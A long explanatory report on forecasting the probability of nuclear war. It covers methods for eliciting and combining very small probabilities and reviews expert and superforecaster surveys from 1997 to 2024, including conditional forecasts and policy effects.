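The hardest part is deciding how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. For nuclear use, the historical record gives a rough estimate. A forecaster might have a tree that gives a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear use per year, but think there is a 10% chance that the tree is badly wrong. If the historical estimate is 1% a year, roughly the figure from Laplace's rule, the corrected estimate is about 0.1% a year. A tree can justify an estimate well below the base rate, but how far below depends on how confident the forecaster is in the tree.

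The same reasoning applies to less extreme estimates. One of Samotsvety's forecasters thought there was about a 25% chance that the London estimate was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. A reader worked out what this meant. If X is the published estimate, the average is

0.75 × X + 0.20 × 10X + 0.05 × 100X = 7.75X.

The forecaster then decided that those doubts were too large and reduced them to about 10% and 0.5%. The smaller doubts would still roughly double the estimate, even after allowing for the chance that it was too high.

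A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. In the report's example, the probability contributed by mistakes would then fall from one in a million to one in a billion. Two event trees rarely reduce the risk of error that much, because the people who build them have usually read the same accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis and may have left out the same branches.

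## Asking people for very small probabilities and combining their answers

Where no record exists, people have to estimate the probability of each branch of an event tree. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting them to state their beliefs as probabilities. The structure matters because the way someone asks a question can change the answer, and when the probabilities are very small, the answer can change by a factor of several hundred thousand.

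### When expert judgement is worth asking for

M. Granger Morgan, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has run elicitations on subjects from climate change to the cost of small reactors. Morgan argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that the method makes sense only if somebody can predict the outcome, which takes more than knowing a great deal about the subject. There is more reason to doubt that anyone can when the outcome depends more on how people behave and less on well-tested science. Morgan also warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, since it is meant for decisions that cannot wait until the research is done.

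Nuclear use meets the condition of urgency but mostly fails that of predictive expertise. Although physicists can predict a warhead's effects on a city, nobody has a record of predicting what a president would do after the first one exploded.

Forecasters of nuclear war also lack the feedback that makes weather forecasters good at their job. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, find that poor probability judgements are common without such feedback. Even when feedback is available, people have to pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one experiment they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than anyone else, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track. Acting on a forecast can also distort the feedback. A waiter who expects a bad tip gives bad service, gets a bad tip and feels vindicated. Acting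 on a forecast of nuclear war can have the opposite effect, because a warning that prompts a government to defuse a crisis will look like a false alarm.

Wright and colleagues also reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public on the likelihood of hazards, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. They conclude that when people cannot learn from results, an analyst can only make sure that their answers are coherent. In their own experiments, people whose answers were more coherent were no better calibrated.

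That is a reason to expect little precision when asking people for the probability of nuclear war, but it is still worth doing because a good procedure can at least remove the errors that come from asking badly.

### From the question to a revised answer

The organisers first choose the experts. Morgan advises them to cover every major school of thought rather than seek a representative sample. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, suggests four to eight experts for a face-to-face meeting and advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another participant.

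Next they define the question so that everyone answers the same one. Numbers are essential because words such as "likely" are too vague. When senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on that word, the lowest probability they thought it could cover varied by a factor of about 10,000. Gaps between questions also cause confusion. The XPT asked about the death of a tenth of humanity and about extinction, but nothing in between. In a comment on the tournament, Vasco Grilo suspected that many people who answered the extinction question were picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. That would leave at least 800,000 people alive, far more than the tournament's limit of 5,000 survivors for extinction. Questions about intermediate death tolls would make the difference obvious.

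The participants then need to review the evidence. People judge an event more probable if they can easily recall examples, so a shared dossier helps them to consider older crises as well as the latest one. They also need practice. At a 2014 workshop that O'Hagan ran on long-term illness among the elderly, five experts spent the whole morning on training, a trial run and the evidence, and began the first real question at 2:15 p.m.

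Each person answers privately and writes down reasons. The best estimate should come last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. Morgan gives the example of a colleague who says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. For a yes-or-no event like nuclear use, the interviewer can similarly ask for the highest and lowest probabilities the person could defend, challenge both, and only then ask for a single figure.

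After that, the group compares answers, discusses the reasons and answers again. The main protocols differ in how much contact they allow between members. Delphi and IDEA descend from the same questionnaire method, SHELF comes from Sheffield, and Roger Cooke invented Cooke's method.

| Protocol | Contact between participants | Final answer | What it guards against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
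| Delphi | Anonymous rounds, with a summary of everyone's answers in between | A formula | Dominant personalities and deference to rank | Little chance to debate reasons |
| SHELF | Private answers, then a meeting with a trained facilitator | The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe | Overlooked evidence, anchoring and overconfidence | Pressure to agree |
| IDEA | Two rounds with a guided discussion in between | A formula | Misunderstandings, without forcing agreement | Discussion can still sway people |
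| Cooke | None | A formula that gives more weight to people who did well on test questions | Treating good and bad judges alike | Needs test questions that resemble the real one |

Nobody knows which protocol is best. A proper trial would randomly assign many experts to different protocols and have them answer questions whose answers later became known, but O'Hagan thinks such trials have seemed impractical. The evidence that Cooke's weighting beats equal weighting comes from held-back test questions, not from the questions people cared about. For nuclear use, the test questions might concern missile tests or border clashes, and skill at predicting those may not carry over.

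### Five per cent or one in 15 million

All these protocols assume that people can express a belief as a number. An experiment run alongside the XPT casts doubt on that assumption for very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, which seemed plausible because it fell between the superforecasters' median and the experts'.

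The institute then showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a randomly chosen newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them the same question, but had them answer by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

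The lower answer is not obviously better. A one in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is about one in 1.2 billion a year. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its yearly risk is about one in a million. The graduates' answer therefore implies that humanity, even with nuclear weapons, is about a thousand times safer than a typical mammal species.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the format or the examples caused the gap, because both changed at once. The format could matter by itself, since a request for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 99, while people usually hear "one in a million" in connection with lotteries. But there is direct evidence that the examples mattered, from a follow-up that Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.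 When the researchers removed the lowest example from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Karger wasn't sure why. They may have had no feel for the numbers, or they may have been trying to say that the risk was as small as possible.

Numbers in a question can shift people's answers even when they carry no information. In training courses, O'Hagan asked about 180 people for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both, on average. A study would need four groups to separate the two explanations for the extinction answers, with two groups answering in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and one group in each pair seeing the examples.

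At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. The gap would probably be smaller for them, because many of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But a gap a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be 750-fold, which is larger than most of the disagreements the XPT was designed to explain. People who are used to probabilities can also use percentages loosely. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

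Karger also described early results from a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, which used questions with known answers. Some ways of asking produced more accurate small probabilities than others, but the experiment had only a few hundred participants so far, and Karger did not know whether the finding would last.

### Why people ignore small risks and then inflate them

Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) explain in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but when asked to think about it, treat it as much more likely than it is. Asking people for a small probability therefore changes the belief that the question is meant to measure.

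People neglect very small probabilities because they have no reason in ordinary life to distinguish one in 100,000 from one in ten million, and ignoring both nearly always works out fine. But a respondent who is asked for a probability can't ignore the event. They picture it, think of reasons it could happen, and need a number that reflects those reasons.

People tend to overestimate very small probabilities because they understate the differences between rare and common events. Researchers have repeatedly asked people how many deaths a year various causes produce and compared the answers with official figures. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalyses eleven such datasets and finds that estimates are roughly proportional to the true figure raised to a power between 0.42 and 0.72, with a median of 0.48. At the median, a cause of death that is 10,000 times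 as common as another gets an estimate only about 80 times as high.

Simple mistakes also push averages up, because an answer can be far above a tiny probability but only slightly below it. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 people answer 0.001%, and the other ten misread the question and answer 50%. The average is then about 0.5%, or 500 times the answer almost everyone gave. A "1 in X" question makes it easy to err in the other direction too, because adding three more zeros takes no effort.

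### Ways to get better answers

Comparisons with known risks seem to help when the risks are similar. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was one in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised the estimate to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. But a forecaster who compares nuclear war with lightning learns only how large one in 300,000 is, because the two risks are not alike in the way that lightning and stings are.

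Any list of comparisons may also anchor people's answers. Organisers can limit this by asking only whether the event is more or less likely than each item, and by including items well above and well below any plausible answer. They can also give different people different lists and check how much the answers depend on the list.

A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold step the same space, so 0.1% to 1% takes up as much of the line as 10% to 100%. On an ordinary scale, everything below 1% sits in the first hundredth of the line. Stan Pinsent, replying to Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. But people tend to spread their answers over whatever categories they see. O'Hagan asked trainees how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. On average, they gave "less than 60" a probability of 7.7% when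 it was one category, and a total of 10.4% when it was split in two. For the same reason, a scale that runs down to one in a trillion would probably draw lower answers than one that stops at one in 10,000.

Another approach is to have people rank events before they put numbers on them. In a 1985 study of 30 hazards, which Wright and colleagues describe, participants put the hazards in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and rated the rest relative to it. For nuclear risk, ranking would reveal anyone who thought ten million deaths more likely than a thousand. However, it doesn't correct the overall level, and every probability in a well-ordered list can be a thousand times too high. The graduates' median for extinction by AI was 40% of their median for all extinction in one format and 50% in the other, so the proportion changed little even though the probabilities themselves fell sharply.

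Asking for each probability in two formats is the easiest remedy and the one most likely to reveal a problem. Someone who answers 5% and then "1 in 15 million" has no settled belief at that level of detail, and the interviewer can ask which answer they would act on. Neither format is safe to use alone. In one short-term forecasting task, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated with probabilities than with odds, though the events were not especially rare. For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) favours counts over percentages with decimals, but warns that readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A fixed denominator, such as "how many times in ten million", avoids that confusion.

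### Combining the answers

Suppose five people have been through all this and give nuclear catastrophe probabilities of 10%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The mean is 3.2% and the median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 0.111. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives

(0.111 × 0.0526 × 0.0101 × 0.001 × 0.00001)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0036,

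which is a probability of about 0.36%. The mean is nine times as high, from the same five answers.

| Five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% | 40% | 40% | 39.8% |
| 10%, 5%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.001% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.36% |
| The same, but the lowest is 0.00001% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.14% |
| The same, but the highest is 50% | 11% | 1% | 0.55% |

The choice of method hardly matters when the answers are close together, but when they span several orders of magnitude, the mean depends almost entirely on the highest ones. The 10% answer alone adds two percentage points, so the mean is at least 2% whatever the other four people answered. The geometric mean is also sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. This sensitivity is why one tiny forecast pulled down Samotsvety's combined estimate for London.

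*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that each method is right under different assumptions. Averaging is correct when each answer describes a different case, exactly one case applies, and all are equally likely. If the five people hold five different theories of how a nuclear crisis would unfold, and these conditions are met, the probability of catastrophe is the mean of their answers, 3.2%. Averaging also keeps the probabilities of separate events consistent with their total. If three people each give a 9% chance to a different one of three mutually exclusive routes to war and 0.1% to each of the other two, everyone puts the total at 9.2%. The means for the three routes also add up to 9.2%, while the medians add up to 0.3%.

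The geometric mean works well when people share a view of the problem and their errors are multiplicative. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes it as an average of log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. If the right answer is 0.1%, and one person is ten times too high and another ten times too low, the geometric mean of their answers is 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean is about 0.5%. On 856 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean scored slightly better than the mean or the median. But scores on such questions depend mainly on forecasts far from zero, so they provide little evidence about how to combine forecasts as low as 0.001%.

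The median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are, so typing errors, bravado and strings of zeros written to mean "no" have little effect on it. With an odd number of answers, it is also the same whether people think in percentages, odds or "1 in X". But it discards real information, such as the fact that two of the five people put the risk at 5% or more.

None of these methods allows for people who each know something the others don't. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and two people with independent evidence each arrive at 5%. Each has found a reason to raise the estimate, so someone who had both reasons should go above 5%. Tammet and colleagues give the formula. With a shared starting probability π and individual odds o₁ and o₂,

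combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π = 0.0526 × 0.0526 × 99 ≈ 0.27,

or a probability of about 21%. Any kind of average would have given 5%.

Forecasting tournaments often approximate this by extremizing, which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää and colleagues, 2015) shows that when forecasters hold different information, slight extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt. For a rare catastrophe, it could make the forecast much worse. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 would turn 0.36% into 0.02%, and in the example of two people at 5%, it would lower the estimate when it should rise. Evidence should push an estimate away from the base rate, but people don't agree on the base rate for unprecedented events.

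Morgan would rather not combine the answers at all. If experts hold very different theories, the combined figure may match nobody's opinion, and the spread is more informative. That is good advice for anyone who can use a spread, but someone who has to compare nuclear risk with another danger needs a single figure. The mean is easiest to defend when the disagreement is like the one between Scoblic and Samotsvety, over whether a nuclear war would stay limited. One of those theories is closer to the truth, and treating the difference as noise would hide the possibility that it is the frightening one. But the mean is also raised by any answers that the percentage format inflated, so it should be trusted only if people still give high answers in a second format and when asked for their reasons. The organisers should choose a method before they see the answers, because afterwards they could pick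 0.36% or 3.2% to suit the conclusion they wanted.

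## What nuclear experts and superforecasters have forecast

Specialists have estimated the probability of nuclear war in at least five surveys since 1997. The questions ranged from the use of a single weapon in combat to the death of a tenth of humanity, so the answers vary partly because the questions differed.

### The surveys since 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock surveyed forecasters in 1988 and 1997, but asked about nuclear war only in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the answers of 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation and 23 well-educated non-specialists in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The specialists' mean probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting warning shots, was 5% within ten years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. Williams and colleagues call the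 50-year figure a median in their list of earlier surveys, but it is a mean.

The short-term figure partly reflects the answer scale. Respondents could choose only 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and Tetlock told them to round down to 0 if they thought the probability was closer to 0 than to 10%. The specialists' ten-year answers had a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of five percentage points, as they would if about half chose 0 and half chose 10%.

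US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 returned it. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005), the median respondent gave a 10% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years and 20% within ten. Most thought a terrorist attack more likely than one by a government. Scouras objects in *Framing the Questions* that the 79 answers to the ten-year question ranged from 0 to 100%, and that the survey did not record respondents' reasoning.

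In 2015, the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, polled 50 national security experts on the probability of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. PS21 (2015) reported a probability of 6.8%, but gave the period as 20 years in one place and 25 in another. Williams and colleagues give the result as 5% in their text and 6.8% in a table. The most likely explanation is that the mean answer was about 8.5% and the median 5%, and that the think tank published the midpoint. The table also gives the deadline as 2030, which is too early and makes the annual rate look too high.

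The XPT followed in 2022, and Williams and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys in 2024.

| Year and respondents | Event | Deadline | Median | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 proliferation specialists | Nuclear weapon used in combat | 2022 | 11% (mean) | 0.5% |
| 1997, the same specialists | Nuclear weapon used in combat | 2047 | 29% (mean) | 0.7% |
| 2005, 79 security specialists | Attack with a nuclear explosion | 2015 | 20% | 2.2% |
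| 2015, 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict that kills over 80 million | 2035 or 2040 | 5% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| 2022, 13 nuclear experts (XPT) | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters (XPT) | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | Ten million deaths | 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | Ten million deaths | 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
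| 2024, 401 members of the public | Ten million deaths | 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |

The table leaves out the Carnegie Endowment workshops, which asked about crises that had already begun.

Lugar's respondents gave by far the highest rate. A few years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they were asked about a nuclear attack of any size, including one by terrorists.

The two superforecaster rates are suspiciously similar. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times the threshold in the 2024 survey, so the annual rate for that many deaths should be much lower. Superforecasters may have become less worried between 2022 and 2024, and the two samples were different. Or their answers may depend only weakly on the number of deaths in the question.

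The XPT asked the same people about several death tolls, which makes its answers easier to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians:

| Group | 1,000 deaths by 2030 | Tenth of humanity by 2030 | Tenth of humanity by 2050 | Tenth of humanity by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 4.5% | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.55% |
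| Existential-risk specialists | 9% | 1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Public | 7% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 2% |

Only four nuclear experts and five existential-risk specialists answered the question about 1,000 deaths, so their medians mean little. The nuclear experts' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 is twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction is more than seven times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that the experts gave such a catastrophe about a 7% chance of ending in extinction, and the superforecasters about 2%. The groups therefore disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether one would happen.

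The Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the best-known expert judgement of nuclear danger, cannot be converted into a probability. Scouras points out that nobody has defined its scale, so we don't know whether ten minutes to midnight means half the risk of five. The clock also misses short crises, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, which began and ended during a period when the clock showed the danger falling.

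### When the deadline passes

The ten years covered by Lugar's survey ended in 2015 without a nuclear attack, which is only weak evidence against a forecast of 20%. Someone who in 2005 thought 20% and 2% equally likely to be the right figure should have raised their confidence in 2% only from 50% to 55%. Only the respondents who had answered 100% were proved wrong.

People often infer too much from an event not happening. Lugar had put the chance of any nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack within five years at no more than about 50%, so five years without one were at least as likely as not. Yet in 2009 a contributor to the blog Arms Control Wonk noted that four years had passed without the worst happening, and suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid.

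A long quiet period is strong evidence against a high annual rate. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin gave a 20% chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year. Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years. One quiet year was weak evidence against Garwin's forecast, but at a steady rate of 20% a year, the chance of the 19 quiet years since then would have been only 1.4%.

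Lugar's respondents also made a forecast that is easier to judge. Their median estimate was that four more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and 69 of the 77 who answered expected at least two. At most one country, North Korea, did so. It first tested a bomb in 2006. Almost everyone's answer was too high, which is better evidence that the group was too pessimistic, at least about proliferation.

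Tetlock's proliferation specialists did much better on a similar question. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the countries that did not. The non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. The results give little reason to trust the specialists more on nuclear war. They gave it an 11% chance by 2022, against the non-specialists' 18%, and no war came, but their forecast made that outcome less than 1.1 times as likely as the non-specialists' did. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a single nuclear war would have put the non-specialists ahead. The two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years were almost identical.

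Superforecasters in the XPT gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, the tournament's first deadline for nuclear forecasts. The few nuclear experts who answered gave 2%. No such event occurred, but this is little evidence of which group forecast better, because the two probabilities were so close.

We also can't treat these non-events as independent evidence, because Lugar's decade lies inside Tetlock's 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will ever know whether the true risk from 1997 to 2022 was 5% a year, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 quiet years would have been 28%.

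### How the 2024 survey worked

Williams and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, first interviewed 14 senior specialists to find possible cruxes. They then emailed 514 experts and advertised through professional networks. To get a range of opinion, they asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree.

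To qualify as experts, people needed at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first survey, between March and May 2024. Forty-one of the 55 invited superforecasters also completed it. All but three of these 151 participants completed the second survey, on policies, that summer.

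Each participant who finished both surveys received $250, plus $50 for every hour beyond five, up to ten extra hours. The average payment was $525, before prizes for good reasoning and accuracy. The median expert spent about 7.5 hours on the surveys and the median superforecaster about 13. Members of the public answered a shorter version for $20 per survey.

The main question was how likely it is that a nuclear catastrophe will kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median forecast was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among the public, but forecasts varied widely within each group.

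| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 18.4 points |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 5.3 points |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 24.9 points |

The experts' forecasts varied so widely that a single figure of 5% describes them poorly. About a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, no higher than the median superforecaster, and two of them answered 0%. Another quarter gave at least 18.5%.

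The public's 10% also looks low compared with ordinary opinion polls. In a February 2024 poll, 67% of American adults thought a nuclear war within ten years was "very likely" or "fairly likely". The poll didn't specify a death toll, and respondents answered in words instead of numbers.

The sample of experts has important gaps. A quarter were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and the survey was available only in English. The results therefore provide little evidence of how specialists in Russia, China or the two Koreas see the risk, though their governments would make many of the decisions that matter. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, and few had experience in government.

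The forecasts are also more than two years old, predating the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan and the 2026 war with Iran. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) announced a 21 October 2025 seminar on an article version of the study. The abstract in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* gives the same medians, 5% and 1%.

Five of the survey's questions fell due in 2026. They asked how many nuclear warheads there would be in the world and in particular countries, how many people would die in 2025 in the war in Ukraine and in other conflicts involving nuclear-armed states, and how many countries would have signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Accurate answers would show that a participant follows these subjects closely, but not that their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe is right.

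### What worried them, and where

Participants with high estimates pointed to tension between nuclear-armed states, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Some feared that disinformation or a misunderstanding could escalate a crisis. Those with low estimates replied that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, that leaders are mostly rational and know a nuclear war could destroy their own countries, and that safety mechanisms have improved. Some added that killing ten million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely even if a nuclear war began.

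Experts who considered deterrence fragile gave somewhat higher risk estimates than those who considered it robust, while superforecasters showed the opposite pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant. By contrast, in Tetlock's 1997 survey, which had only 34 respondents, people who considered deterrence fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.77 depending on the period.

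Williams and colleagues also asked which conflict would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. Participants divided the risk fairly evenly among five pairs of adversaries, giving slightly more to the pair of Russia and NATO. For four of the pairs, the study reports separate medians for experts who chose to answer detailed questions about that pair and for those who chose a different pair.

| Adversaries | Experts who chose this pair | Other experts |
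|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| North and South Korea | 28% | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |
| China and the United States | 15% | 10% |

The fifth pair was Israel and Iran. Experts on Korea were significantly more likely than others to expect the catastrophe to start in Korea. They may know something the others don't, or people may choose to study the conflicts that worry them most.

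### Reading the conditional forecasts

For each possible crux, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen before 2030. They then said how the event would change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2045. A multiplier of 2 means the event would double that estimate. "Conflict" here means more than 500 deaths in one calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
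|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Conflict between Russia and a NATO member other than the US | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Conflict between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, not a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
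| Terrorists or another non-state group acquire nuclear weapons | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |

The most alarming event is not always the one that contributes most to the total risk, because its probability matters too. The share of possible catastrophes that would include an event is

share = chance of the event × multiplier.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 5%, and an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance and would double that risk to 10%. The chance of both is then 25% × 10% = 2.5%, half of the total 5%. If a conflict between Russia and the United States has a 5% chance and would triple the risk to 15%, the chance of both that conflict and a catastrophe is 5% × 15% = 0.75%, or 15% of the total. The shares for different events can add up to more than 100%, because one catastrophe could involve several of them.

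That doesn't mean that ruling out an invasion of Taiwan would halve the risk. If the total is 5% and 2.5% of it comes with an invasion, the risk without one is

(5% − 2.5%) ÷ 75% = 3.3%.

Knowing that China would not invade should lower the estimate by a third, while ruling out the conflict between Russia and the United States would lower it only to about 4.5%.

Even a third may overstate the effect of preventing the invasion. Participants said how much they would change their forecast on learning of an invasion, and part of that change would come from learning that China's leaders were more willing to take risks than they had thought. The regional estimates also suggest a smaller effect, since the experts typically gave China and the United States only a 10% to 15% chance of being the main cause of a catastrophe.

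Calculations like these are rough because the median estimate of an invasion and the median multiplier may come from different experts. Only 36 experts gave a usable multiplier for Taiwan. The multiplier an expert can give also depends on their starting estimate, since a risk of 0.1% can be multiplied by 30, but a risk of 20% reaches 100% when multiplied by five.

The medians for nuclear detonations show how badly the pieces can fit together. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a deliberate detonation before 2030, and a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent one, in which a state wrongly believes it is retaliating. At the same annual rates, the chances by 2045 would be about 3.6% and 4.7%. The experts' median multipliers of 4 and 3 would raise a 5% risk of catastrophe to 20% and 15%. Adding up the two routes gives

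3.6% × 20% + 4.7% × 15% ≈ 1.4%.

That is less than a third of the experts' direct estimate of 5%, although nearly every nuclear catastrophe would have to begin in one of these two ways. Some experts may expect the danger to grow after 2030. The medians also don't show how worried some experts were, since about a quarter of them gave at least a 10% chance to each kind of detonation by 2030.

Many proposed cruxes would not change the median participant's estimate, including a North Korean nuclear test, summits between adversaries, submarines becoming easier to detect and an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first. An accidental detonation would also leave the median estimate unchanged, although about half of the experts would raise their estimates after one. Roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, because the shock might persuade governments to act.

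### Six policies

The second survey asked how six general policies would affect the risk. This time, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only changes caused by the policy itself. For example, participants were to ignore the possibility that a treaty between Russia and the United States was a sign that relations had already improved.

| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption | Superforecasters: chance of adoption |
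|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| "Failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint risk assessment and limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test-ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
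| US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to end production of material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not asked | Not asked |

Supporters of the crisis network often cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as proof that leaders need to be able to talk. Sceptics replied that some states have ignored existing hotlines, and that a network would not remove the reasons for conflict. Some participants thought failsafe reviews would do little, because they mainly address accidents and most of the danger comes from deliberate use. Ending the president's sole authority was the most divisive proposal. About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought it would increase the risk, because it would slow the American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

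If the six effects were independent, combining the experts' medians would give a cut of about 65%, so their 50% estimate for the whole package allows for some overlap. The same calculation gives 36% for the superforecasters, less than the 42% they estimated for the package. They may have expected the policies to reinforce one another, or the gap may be another effect of combining medians.

The same problem affects cuts measured in percentage points. For the treaty on bomb material, a 9% cut in a 5% risk would be 0.45 percentage points. But when Williams and colleagues calculated the reduction separately for each expert and took the median, they got 0.01 points. For the crisis network, the first method gives 1.25 points and the second gives 0.85. The reductions calculated person by person are better for comparing policies.

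Participants also estimated what $500 million for a non-profit campaign would achieve. The median expert thought it would raise the chance of a crisis network from 15% to 25%, and the median superforecaster from 10% to 18%. Williams and colleagues warn against using the survey to calculate value for money, because it covered only one threshold and much of the benefit of prevention may come from avoiding even larger wars. They also acknowledge that their list favoured restraint over stronger arsenals, which some experts believe would reduce the risk by strengthening deterrence.

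### Forecasting platforms and combined estimates

Forecasting platforms can update their estimates much more often than surveys. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus recruited a team of its professional forecasters. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that they gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, which they considered similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. That forecast expired at the end of 2022, so it isn't an estimate of today's risk. It also excluded a limited nuclear strike in Ukraine, which many people had in mind when they asked about nuclear risk that year.

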